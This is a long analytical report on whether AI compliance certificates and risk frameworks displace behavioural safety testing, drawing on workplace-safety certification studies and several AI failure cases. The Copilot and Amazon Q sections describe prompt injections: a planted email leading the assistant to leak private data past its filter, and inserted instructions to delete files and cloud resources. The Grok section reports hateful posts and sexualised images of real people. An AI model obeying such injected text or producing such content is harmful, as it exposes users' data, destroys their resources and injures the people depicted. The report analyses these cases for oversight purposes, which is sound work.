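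Publication can also change without any change in testing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. According to Stanford HAI, the average score rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The largest gaps in disclosure concern training data, computing power and effects after release, so the fall may have little to do with safety tests. But companies were also adopting policies in 2025, so anyone who used published tests to measure testing that year could mistake growing secrecy for crowding out.

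Salesforce has since released a report with more detail on how it reviews, tests and corrects its AI, including its agents. If the next edition of the index lists tests for Agentforce, Salesforce might have started testing, or it might have started writing about tests it already ran. The second possibility would not fit the crowding-out account well, because extra documentation would have made the testing visible.

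Frontier developers show that a company can both document its safety practices and test its models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review by a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework and solid evaluations of whether its models can do research and development on their own. The reviewers found that five developers, including Anthropic, had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Anthropic's example counts against the idea that documentation always displaces testing. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because Anthropic might have tested more without the paperwork, and it has far more money than most companies that buy certificates.

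### A comparison that could show crowding out

Better data would cover both the documents and the tests that each organisation produced, including unpublished ones. The US government's inventories of its AI uses are a promising source, because federal rules require agencies to complete both an impact assessment and pre-deployment testing for high-impact AI. If an inventory listed both for each system, researchers could count how many systems had an assessment but no test, and check whether agencies with many assessments fell behind on tests.

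Even then, an agency that takes rules seriously will probably do both the paperwork and the testing, and a careless one neither, so the two could rise and fall together even if the paperwork slowed testing down. An inventory entry is also a document, so an official can tick "tested" after an afternoon of easy questions, much as the insurer's claims manager could under ISO/IEC 42001.

To show crowding out, researchers would need to follow the same companies over several years, starting before each company began writing its compliance documents. They would record hours spent on testing, the number of hostile prompts tried and the share of updates tested before release. The best comparison group would be similar companies that got their certificates a few years later, because comparing companies that all wanted a certificate removes some of the selection effect.

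Suppose companies in both groups spent an average of 400 hours testing each major release. After the first group's certification, its average rises to 440 hours, while the average for companies still waiting to start rises to 520. The estimated effect of certification is the difference between the two changes:

(440 − 400) − (520 − 400) = −80 hours

The certified companies tested more than before, but about 15% less than the 520 hours we would have expected without the documentation work. If the comparison group had risen only to 410 hours, the estimate would be +30 hours, and certification would have increased testing.

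This calculation assumes that testing in both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. Researchers could check whether the two groups' testing moved together in earlier years, but the assumption could still be wrong. For example, a company might seek a certificate just as it launches a riskier product, and test more because of the product. The study would then miss some crowding out unless it compared companies with similar launches.

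It would also have to be large. Say that changes in testing hours typically vary between companies by 40 percentage points (the standard deviation, σ), and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10 points (δ) at the usual 5% significance level. The number of companies needed in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² = 2 × 7.84 × 16 ≈ 250

Detecting an effect of 20 points would take about 63 agents in each group. The 40-point figure is a guess, but a sample of 30 agents, nearly all of which have a documented standard, is clearly too small.

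Few companies would volunteer this information, and certification bodies see their clients' test records in confidence. EU regulators may have better access once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. They could use the dated test reports in companies' technical files to count tests by year, at least from then on, but the reports wouldn't show how much a company tested before it started preparing its documents.

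A study of this kind should also record which companies have the same engineers write the documents and run the tests, because an average across all companies could hide a large effect that occurs only at those.

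## Do management-system certificates go with better safety in other industries?

In workplace safety, companies with a management-system certificate often have fewer injuries than similar companies without one, and certification probably causes part of the difference. In information security, which is closer to AI, researchers don't seem to have checked whether certified companies suffer fewer data breaches. Serious harm can follow when auditors check a manufacturer's system but not its product, as happened with the French breast-implant maker PIP.

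### Separating a careful company from a useful certificate

Suppose factories with a safety certificate have 3 injuries a year per 100 workers, and factories without one have 4.5. The certificate may have prevented injuries, or careful factories may have been more likely to apply for it (a selection effect).

Older records help to tell these apart. Suppose that before anyone was certified, the first group had 4 injuries per 100 workers and the second had 5. A gap of 1 already existed, so certification can explain at most the other 0.5. This calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is the same one used for testing hours above. Injury studies usually give the result as a ratio. Here, injuries fell to 75% of their earlier level in the certified factories and to 90% in the others. Since 0.75/0.90 is about 0.83, the certified factories had about 17% fewer injuries than we would have expected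 from the trend in the others.

The method removes any difference that stays the same over time, such as a manager who has always been strict, but not a difference in trends. If injuries are falling faster in car plants than in sawmills, and car plants get most of the certificates, the estimated effect of certification will include whatever else is making car plants safer. Researchers therefore match each certified factory with an uncertified one of similar size and industry, and often with a similar injury record. Some match on a propensity score, the estimated chance that a factory with those characteristics would get certified.

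Neither method fully accounts for other changes that happen at the same time as certification, or for a factory that applies after an unusually bad year and would probably have improved anyway.

### Injuries after certification

OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for managing workplace safety until ISO 45001 replaced it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required processes and procedures but set no performance level, such as a maximum number of injuries. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using matching and difference-in-differences, they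 estimated that certification then cut the number of cases by a further 20%.

Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24%. This is reassuring, because they should have risen if certified companies had improved their records mostly by giving hurt workers light duties instead of time off, which doesn't prevent injuries.

The study is good evidence of a real effect, but it covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, and certification was not randomly assigned. BSI, which sells certification, overstates the result by presenting the research as conclusive proof that such a standard benefits an organisation.

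A much larger Canadian study, McLeod and Macpherson's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (2024), found a smaller difference. It matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified ones. Injuries that led to time off work fell 14% more in the certified firms. Disabling injuries, which in Alberta also include those where the worker moves to modified duties, fell only 3% more, and the confidence interval just reached zero. Some of the 14% may therefore have come from moving injured workers to modified duties rather than preventing injuries. Certified firms had a financial reason to do this, because the programme can lower their insurance premiums.

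The details of the audit seem to matter too. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) describes an analysis of audit scores in British Columbia's construction industry, in which firms that scored 96% to 100% had clearly different injury rates from those that scored the minimum of 80%. Six of the audit's 14 parts accounted for most of the difference, especially those on assessing hazards and investigating incidents. If the same is true of AI, a customer could learn more from the insurer's risk register and its record of past chatbot mistakes than from its AI policy.

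The benefits may also take years to appear. Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, followed 1,680 firms in an Ontario programme that pays rebates for completing safety topics. They found no significant effect on lost-time injuries overall. When they left out COVID-19 claims, injuries fell 9% more at firms that joined in the programme's first months than at matched firms, and 11% more at firms that joined the following year. In the earlier group, the estimated reduction grew from 5% in the first year, which could be chance, to 15% in the fourth. Manufacturers benefited most, and healthcare firms didn't benefit.

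*OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) offers indirect evidence on whether safety management displaces other work. Lo and colleagues reasoned that a certificate that only impressed customers would raise sales and change nothing else, while safety work that took time from production would lower productivity and profits. In their sample of 211 certified US manufacturers, safety, sales, productivity and profitability all improved relative to what they expected. On average, safety management didn't seem to hurt production, but it could still have displaced other safety work, such as inspecting machines, which the study didn't measure.

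### Studies that found little or nothing

Not every study has found that certified workplaces are safer. In *The consequences of ISO 45001*, Joo and Baek (2023) compared 652 matched pairs of certified and uncertified Korean manufacturing workplaces. Safety representatives at the certified workplaces gave higher ratings for management's commitment to safety and workers' participation, but these workplaces did not have significantly fewer injuries or deaths. Joo and Baek suggest that companies may often use the certificate as a symbol, which would be a case of decoupling.

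The survey's figures are also compatible with certification improving safety. The certified workplaces averaged 0.24 injuries and the others 0.33, a 27% difference that is larger than the US effect. But the certified workplaces also had more deaths on average. Most of the workplaces had fewer than 50 employees, so there were too few injuries and deaths to rule out chance as the explanation for either difference. The survey also took place only once, so nobody could check whether the certified workplaces had improved.

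In Spain, the selection effect ran the other way. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, studied 5,147 firms and found only a loose link between certification and fewer accidents. Firms in dangerous industries were more likely to be certified, perhaps because they had more need to show they were safe, which makes the certificate look worse in a simple comparison. About 45% of building firms had a certificate, compared with 29% of organisations in public administration and education. Among building firms, the certified ones had 0.6 serious accidents per 1,000 employees and the others had 5.3. But the certified firms were also bigger, and bigger firms tended to have fewer accidents anyway.

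We don't know which AI companies are most likely to seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification. It might be careful companies, or it might be companies under pressure to get certified because their products are risky. Simply comparing the number of failures at certified and uncertified companies could therefore make certification look more or less effective than it is.

### South Africa's five-star scheme

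Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, studied a South African scheme that awarded companies up to five stars. Auditors from NOSA, which ran the scheme, scored about 300 components, some more concrete than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. For example, a stack of goods could be no taller than three times the shortest side of its base. The rating also depended on recent injuries. To get five stars, a company needed an audit score of at least 91% and no more than one disabling incident per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 people work in a year.

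Hedlund surveyed manufacturers that NOSA had rated between 1997 and 1999 and got 234 usable replies. The table compares deaths and permanently disabling injuries at these firms with the numbers expected at the national rate for manufacturing.

| Rating | Deaths | Deaths expected | Disabling injuries | Disabling injuries expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three stars | 5 | 5.4 | 26 | 47 |
| Four stars | 15 | 12.8 | 28 | 136 |
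| Five stars | 9 | 13.5 | 45 | 176 |
| Elite award above five stars | 0 | 5.9 | 8 | 60 |
| All | 29 | 37.6 | 107 | 419 |

Permanently disabling injuries were 74% below the expected number, a difference far too large to be chance, but the 23% shortfall in deaths could be chance. The elite award also makes the comparison of deaths look too favourable, because companies needed a record free of deaths to compete for it and lost the award if somebody died. Without those companies, there were 29 deaths, against about 32 expected.

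There was no control group, companies reported their own injuries, and those with more stars were more likely to reply. Hedlund still thinks it plausible that the scheme prevented injuries, and calls the rating a sound but imperfect predictor of them. The rating predicted injuries partly because companies with many recent injuries couldn't get many stars.

Some companies also seem to have fooled the auditors. The audits were voluntary and looked back only a year, so a company could skip one after a bad accident and return later with a clean record. Hedlund describes a safety officer who hid the deaths of two contractors this way. Most respondents disagreed that they could hide a sensitive safety issue from an auditor. Those who thought they could tended to admit that their company put other things ahead of safety when it was busy, but their ratings weren't significantly lower.

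Earlier studies of South African mines were much more negative. In 1988 Eisner and Leger found no correlation between a mine's star rating and its accident rate. Reported injuries had fallen at top-rated mines but deaths hadn't, so they suspected that the scheme encouraged mines to report fewer injuries. A public inquiry in 1995 saw no basis for encouraging such systems, partly because large disasters kept happening at highly rated mines.

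Hedlund answers that most of the gold mines had four or five stars by then, so there was too little variation to show whether mines with more stars were safer. This could explain the missing correlation, and the AI Agent Index has the same problem, since 25 of its 30 agents have a documented standard. But the lack of variation doesn't explain why deaths stayed level while reported injuries fell. Anyone who uses incident reports to judge AI certificates should look for a similar pattern, because a company that wants to keep its certificate has a reason to report less.

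### ISO/IEC 27001 and data breaches

Among standards with a long record, ISO/IEC 27001, the management-system standard for information security, is the most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. In both security and AI safety, software changes often and people attack it deliberately. Tens of thousands of organisations hold the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, so one might expect studies of how often they are breached.

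But earlier studies dealt mainly with why companies seek the certificate and what gets in their way, Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen report in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*. A few examined share prices. Studies of 32 and 25 certified companies found no benefit from announcing the certificate, while a study of 111 announcements found that prices rose. A rising share price shows that investors expect the certificate to help, but investors can't see most of a company's security either.

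Breaches would be harder to count than injuries because some companies never notice them. A certified company with good monitoring may notice more of its breaches. Companies that hold a lot of personal data are also more attractive to thieves and more likely to need a certificate. Both problems would make certificates look less effective than they are, but if careful companies are more likely to seek certificates, that would make certificates look more effective.

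South Korea has published figures for its ISMS-P certificate, which is modelled on ISO/IEC 27001. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?*, 27 of 263 certified companies had suffered data breaches by December 2025, and none had lost the certificate. We can learn little from this rate of about 10% without the rate for similar uncertified companies.

The rewards are easier to judge. A company that broke the data-protection law could have part of its fine cut by up to half if it held the certificate. This partial safe harbour raises the reward for documents (b_p in the model above) even where the documents failed to prevent a breach. SK Telecom, a mobile operator, couldn't get the reduction because its certificate covered only certain customer services.

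The Korean government seems to have decided that audits for its information security certificate relied too much on documents and not enough on testing. The law firm Shin & Kim describes a reform announced in April 2026 that adds live demonstrations, vulnerability checks and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a company's systems. The Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Overhaul of Information Security Certification Program* reports that the certificate will also have to cover important equipment connected to outside networks. *3755만명 개인정보 털린 쿠팡, 보안인증 박탈되나…9일 청문* (박, 2026) reports that the government is considering revoking the online retailer Coupang's certificate and will hold a hearing on 9 December 2026, after a breach that affected about 37.55 million people.

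### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants in many countries. To sell them in the EU, it needed a notified body, the kind of independent organisation that also assesses some AI systems under the AI Act. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which assessed its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland's auditors made eight visits to PIP, all announced in advance. They didn't examine the implants or PIP's business records.

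In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that didn't meet the quality standards. It was cheaper than the approved gel, and PIP's staff had hidden it from the auditors. Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* recounts the case of Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008. She had them removed, but by then PIP was insolvent, so she sued the auditor, TÜV Rheinland. She argued that the auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that PIP wasn't buying enough of the approved silicone.

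The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law on medical devices required of TÜV Rheinland. On 16 February 2017 the Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take the steps needed to find out.

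A notified body had to investigate once it had grounds for suspicion, but it didn't have to make the checks most likely to raise suspicion. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but left national courts to decide whether those people could sue (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Defective medical devices*). Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but a Paris appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

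The European Commission had already recommended unannounced audits in 2013, and Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reports that the judgment left people in the industry unsure whether these audits were still necessary. A new EU regulation soon settled the matter by requiring a notified body to visit without warning at least once every five years. During the visit, the notified body normally also has to test a sample of the devices. The regulation has applied since May 2021, with long transition periods for older devices.

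Even a small sample can expose a fraud of this size. If half of a company's implants contain the wrong silicone and an auditor picks five at random, the chance that all five contain the right silicone is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But the auditor has to choose the implants, because the company could supply five good ones. Similarly, a developer could show an auditor a more careful version of the claims chatbot than the one on the insurer's website.

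The PIP case shows that regulators can accept an audit of a management system where they could have required a test of the product. It took a scandal and a new regulation to change that. But PIP was committing fraud, and most companies with weak tests are not. The case also doesn't show that paperwork took time away from testing, since PIP already knew what was in its implants.

### What carries over to AI

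The workplace studies are encouraging for supporters of ISO/IEC 42001. They suggest that a standard can reduce harm without requiring a particular level of performance, because a company that has to look for hazards finds some it can fix. In the better studies, injuries usually fell or stayed about the same after certification. We would expect them to rise if safety certificates regularly displaced the work that prevents injuries.

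But certified factories also work under safety laws, with government inspectors and a legal duty to record injuries, so the studies measure what a certificate adds to those protections. An AI company may have no inspector and few duties to report anything, so safety there would depend more on the certificate. Many factory hazards are also easy to recognise. A safety manager can see that a saw has no guard, but the insurer may have to test its chatbot to find out that it gives in when a policyholder claims to be a lawyer.

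It would also be much harder to find out whether an AI certificate worked. An employer knows when a worker breaks an arm, but if an insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a policyholder that a flooded kitchen isn't covered, the policyholder may believe it and pay for the repairs, and nobody will record a failure. A company that starts testing properly will also discover more failures, so its record could get worse as its product gets safer.

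Rare failures add a statistical problem. If events happen independently, the variance of a count is about equal to its average. Suppose certification cuts serious failures by 20%, and researchers want the same 80% chance of detecting this as in the study of testing hours above. With equal-sized groups, the number of failures (N) they need in the uncertified group is roughly

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.8) / 0.2² ≈ 350

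At 3 injuries a year per 100 workers, a group of about 12,000 workers would have roughly 350 injuries in a year. If each insurer learns of two serious chatbot failures a year, researchers would have to follow 175 uncertified insurers for a year to count 350 failures, and they would need 175 certified insurers for comparison. This calculation assumes that every insurer reports its failures honestly.

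Researchers could avoid much of this by provoking failures themselves instead of waiting for someone to report them. They could put the same questions to the public chatbots of insurers that are seeking a certificate and of similar insurers that aren't, and repeat this every few months before and after certification. To tell an error rate of 5% from one of 4%, they would need about 6,700 questions per group, and more if errors cluster in a few chatbots. They would still miss any failures that their questions didn't provoke.

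## What went wrong in certified or documented AI systems that failed?

AI products have failed while their makers held certificates, but in the cases below nobody has shown that a company skipped a test because it had a certificate or a published framework.

For each case, we need to know what document existed, when it took effect and what it covered. We also need to know what failed, whether a behavioural test would have caught it, and whether the document displaced that test. A failure counts fully against a certificate only if the certificate came first and covered what failed. The failure at LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, probably meets both conditions, and the Microsoft 365 Copilot failure partly meets them. The failures of the Amazon Q coding extension and the chatbot Grok don't, but they show how easy it is to overestimate what a document covers.

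| Failure | Document in place | Did it cover what failed? | Would a behavioural test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and SOC 2 reports | Probably | Only a test of the published package |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | New SOC 2 report | Probably | Staff already knew of the exposed key |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes, but the flaw was older | Yes |
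| Amazon Q coding extension, July 2025 | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for other AWS services | Apparently not | Probably not |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Draft risk framework | No | Yes |
| Grok's images, January 2026 | Risk framework | Hardly | Yes |

### The dispute over Delve

LiteLLM makes a gateway that lets developers access more than 100 AI models through one interface. The developer of the insurer's claims chatbot might use it to switch between language models.

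LiteLLM's certificates were for information security, not AI management. By April 2025, it was telling customers it had an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type I report, which covers the design of a company's controls on a single date. It was still working on a Type II report, which covers whether the controls worked over a period, but its website listed one by March 2026. LiteLLM offered the reports on request to customers on its enterprise plan, so users of the free package couldn't easily check the reports' scope.

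According to TechInformed, the news site TechCrunch reported that the compliance firm Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work. Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that it says can get a company ready for an audit in days instead of months.

In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients, accused the company of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, described a platform full of documents that clients only had to accept, including ten standard risks and minutes of board meetings that never took place. Delve's software also produced a public "trust page" of the client's security measures before the client had done any work. The page listed a penetration test and data-recovery exercises, but DeepDelver writes that the client had only an automated scan for weaknesses and never did the exercises.

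DeepDelver's most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and the audit firms signed them without checking. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises further claims that some conclusions were written before the audit period had ended, and that reports described controls as effective even though evidence of incident-response tests was missing.

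Delve denies this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. The company says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that clients can bring their own auditor. It describes the minutes and policies as templates that clients are responsible for correcting, and argues that reports look alike because the frameworks are standardised.

The founders were more apologetic in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, in which Kaushik admits that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. The company was removing some audit firms from its network, offering clients free re-audits and penetration tests, and halting any automation that interacted with audits. But Kaushik maintains that the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, and that an attacker had become a customer under false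 pretences to steal the data.

Curry (2026) reported in *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps* that Delve had stopped demonstrating its product and that Insight Partners, which led its $32 million funding round, had removed a public post about the investment. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post from Captain Compliance, a company that offers privacy audits, reports that Delve also left the start-up programme Y Combinator. Investors may distance themselves to protect their own reputations, so these events are weak evidence of whether the allegations are true.

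Delve and its accuser, DeepDelver, agree that Delve supplied ready-made minutes and policies and that its platform provided draft reports. They disagree about whether clients corrected the documents and whether the auditors did any testing of their own. DeepDelver had leaked reports and first-hand experience but remains anonymous, and Delve had an obvious interest in denying the accusations. Neither account establishes what LiteLLM's auditors did.

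The allegations, if true, don't fit the idea that paperwork takes time away from testing. DeepDelver recalls a sales call in which Delve promised compliance for ten hours of work instead of hundreds, which would leave engineers more time to test. The damage would come through customers, who have little reason to ask for a penetration test if a trust page already lists one. That lowers the reward for testing (b_t in the model above). DeepDelver writes that the page helped the client close deals. This is the third of the four claims at the start, that customers accept certificates in place of results, and here the certificate itself may have been based on fabrications.

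We don't know what the client would have tested without Delve. DeepDelver admits that colleagues wanted to finish quickly and adopted inaccurate policies because they had no time to rewrite them, so the company might not have paid for a penetration test anyway.

### LiteLLM's first malicious release

On 24 March 2026, six days after DeepDelver's article, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. These versions sent the attackers passwords, cloud credentials and other keys from any computer that installed them.

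*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner made by another company. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically to check its code, and always fetched the latest version instead of a fixed, reviewed one. Attackers had tampered with Trivy a few days earlier. The scanner could read the passwords for publishing new LiteLLM releases because LiteLLM stored them permanently in an environment shared by every step of the process. The attackers used these passwords to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

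PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. A researcher at another firm noticed the attack because a bug in the malware made it crash. TechInformed found that a week later, users downloaded LiteLLM about 3.5 million times in a single day. At that rate, users would download it almost 100,000 times in 40 minutes, though many of those downloads would be of older, safe versions.

*LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure looks high relative to the download rate, so it may include pipelines that used LiteLLM but never installed a malicious version.

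None of this involved an AI model's behaviour. The closest thing to a behavioural test would have been to install the published package on an isolated computer and watch what it tried to read and send. The attackers bypassed the main version of LiteLLM's code, and Dholakia and Jaff report that no malicious code reached it. LiteLLM could therefore have tested that version thoroughly and found nothing.

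A competent auditor could have found all three weaknesses (the shared environment, the permanent passwords and the unfixed version of Trivy) by reading the configuration files and asking a few questions. TechInformed notes that SOC 2 has a criterion for managing vendors, which gives an auditor a place to report problems with outside suppliers. If DeepDelver is right, perhaps nobody checked for them, but if Delve is right, an independent auditor may have missed the problem, accepted the risk or worked to a scope that left out the release process.

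LiteLLM then increased both its paperwork and its testing. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would get a new SOC 2 Type 2 report and a new ISO 27001 certificate with help from independent auditors and Vanta, a different compliance firm. The company also hired the security firm Veria Labs to examine its gateway and started paying outsiders who reported serious flaws. LiteLLM reported fixing a critical flaw that let people bypass the login in one optional configuration, and later another submitted through the reward programme.

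Testing and compliance work both increased at LiteLLM in the spring because of the attack, so we can learn almost nothing from this case about how either affects the other, including whether certification encourages testing.

### The second release, after a new audit

LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* describes the new report as validated by an independent auditor, and the archive of LiteLLM (2026) dates the announcement to 8 September. Six weeks later, on 21 October, attackers published another malicious version.

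This case is more useful than the first, because nobody seems to dispute the new report. The sequence of events is also unusually clear. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives this account:

1. On 27 May an employee accidentally put an administrator's key for an internal system into a public code repository. About three hours later a colleague or the same employee deleted the file, and staff noted that they had to cancel the key. Nobody did, and the key remained visible in the repository's history.
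2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into the internal system. There the attacker found a far more powerful credential, which gave control over all of LiteLLM's code on GitHub, the site where the company keeps it. The system should have had a credential limited to a few repositories.
3. The attacker used that control to collect the credentials of two engineers.
4. Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, because it wanted to publish more often. The attacker used one engineer's credential to start the release and the other's to approve it.

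The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 40 minutes. Wang adds that the attacker could have removed the approval rule anyway, so relaxing it may not have decided the outcome.

LiteLLM's staff knew about this key in May but failed to finish a task on their own list, a lapse that a management system is supposed to prevent. This was policy–practice decoupling. A penetration tester who searched the company's public repositories for working keys might well have found the key at any time during the summer, but more testing would mostly have confirmed what the staff already knew.

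The key was still valid when LiteLLM announced its new report. An auditor who picked that May entry from the list and asked for proof that the key no longer worked would have found the problem, but the entry may have fallen outside the auditor's sample or the audit period.

Preparing for the audit may have distracted staff from cancelling the key, but Wang blames human error and doesn't mention the audit. LiteLLM's blog posts from late May to early September are mostly about new features, support for new models and bug fixes. If the staff were too busy, product work is a likelier reason than compliance.

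Together, the two attacks also suggest that fraud isn't needed to explain why LiteLLM's first certificates didn't protect its customers, since an apparently proper audit didn't protect them either.

### EchoLeak and Microsoft's certificate

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails, documents and calendar. On 25 March 2025, Bell (2025) announced in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* that Mastermind, an accredited body, had certified Copilot and Copilot Chat. Bell also describes Microsoft's responsible-AI programme as aligned with the four functions of the NIST AI RMF. So the product had both of the documents that AI companies most often cite.

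In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could pick up the email while looking for relevant material, follow the instructions and send private information to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

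The certificate covered the affected product, but the flaw was older than the certificate. Aim Security had reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, so Microsoft knew about it when Bell made the announcement. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, which means customers used a certified product with a critical flaw for roughly two months.

This shows that certification doesn't rule out a serious behavioural weakness, but it can't show that the certificate made Microsoft less careful, because the flaw came first. Work towards the certificate may have begun in 2024 and taken time from testers, but no evidence of that has come out. Microsoft had foreseen the danger and built a filter to detect planted instructions of this kind, but Aim Security's researchers found a way around it.

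A behavioural test could have caught the flaw, since Aim Security found it by giving Copilot hostile input and watching what it did. Microsoft's own testers might have found it too with more time or different ideas, though even a large red team can't try every wording of an email.

An auditor might see the same episode as good news. The file would show that an outsider reported a problem, Microsoft rated its severity, and engineers fixed it before anyone was known to have been harmed. The auditor might question why the fix took about four months, but the process exists and worked in the end. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Copilot's next certification audit, in 2026, recorded no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement.

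When an auditor reports "zero findings", it means the auditor found no requirement that Microsoft's management system fails to meet. Security researchers use "finding" to mean a way to make Copilot misbehave, so a customer could easily take the auditor's result to mean that no such way was found.

Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* explains that a customer who wants certification must engage an assessor for its own organisation and its own use of Copilot. The same page recommends tools to find files that employees have shared too widely, which matters for flaws like EchoLeak because Copilot can leak only what it can read. If our insurer lets every employee's Copilot search every medical report in its claims files, a planted email could expose far more medical reports than it would at an insurer with tighter permissions. Neither the certificate nor any test that Microsoft runs on its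 own systems would reveal this difference in permissions.

### Two products called Amazon Q

AWS's November 2024 certificate covers Amazon Q Business, an assistant that answers employees' questions from company data. Amazon Q Developer, which helps programmers write code and can run commands on their computers, isn't among the four services that AWS named.

In July 2025 someone inserted a hostile prompt into the Amazon Q Developer extension for a popular code editor, and AWS released the altered version to users. The prompt contained instructions for the AI to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS later attributed the incident to a credential in its build system that had too many permissions. It said a syntax error kept the harmful code from running and no customer resources were affected. AWS withdrew the version and published a clean one.

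Unless AWS had added the extension to the certificate's scope by July, the incident wasn't a failure of a certified product. That would explain how AWS could pass its first surveillance audit four months later with no findings. The auditors would have had no duty to examine the extension, although they might have asked whether the build systems for the certified services contained the same kind of credential.

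Even so, a programmer whose employer had checked that "Amazon Q" was certified could have installed this extension with misplaced confidence. Buyers can avoid this mistake by comparing the exact product name with the list on the certificate.

Behavioural testing would probably have missed the prompt. If the code couldn't run, the extension would have behaved normally even if a tester had used it for a week. Someone reading the change before release would have been much more likely to catch the prompt, because an instruction to delete everything is hard to overlook. The controls needed here were therefore code review and tighter permissions, which a management system can require and an auditor can check.

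### Grok and the limits of a risk framework

xAI, the maker of Grok, is a different kind of case because its document was a framework that it wrote for itself. In February 2025 xAI published a draft, which dealt mainly with people using AI to cause mass harm, for instance with biological weapons, and with humans losing control of AI. The draft was meant for future models.

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on the social network X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised a few days later and blamed a change to Grok's instructions, which had been live for 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts by users. The instructions had also told Grok not to be afraid of offending people.

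The framework couldn't have prevented this, since it was a draft and covered other dangers. A fairly simple test that might have taken an afternoon could have caught the problem before release. Suppose the new instructions made Grok produce something hateful in reply to 2% of provocative posts. If xAI had tried the instructions on 200 such posts before using them, it would have had about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of seeing at least one hateful reply.

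xAI issued its final framework in August 2025. It was more specific than the draft and included numerical limits for some tests, but it still concentrated on mass harm and loss of control. From late December, X users got Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. The images circulated publicly for days before X limited the feature, first to paying subscribers and then by blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

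A tester with a photograph and a one-line request could have discovered that Grok would do this. But xAI probably had that information. Anyone at the company could see the results on X, and xAI had marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals. If a company is willing to accept a risk, a test that confirms the risk won't stop the release unless someone has the authority and the desire to act on the result.

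The framework may have steered xAI's testers towards weapons and away from images of real people. This would be a subtle form of crowding out, in which total testing stays the same but testers neglect whatever the document leaves out. xAI's records could show whether this happened. The public evidence fits at least as well with the explanation that xAI had few people working on these harms and wouldn't have tested for them under any framework.

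The regulators' response is relevant to the fourth claim, that regulators accept documents in place of results. After the July posts, a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked, and Poland's digital minister asked the European Commission to investigate. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January, California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January.

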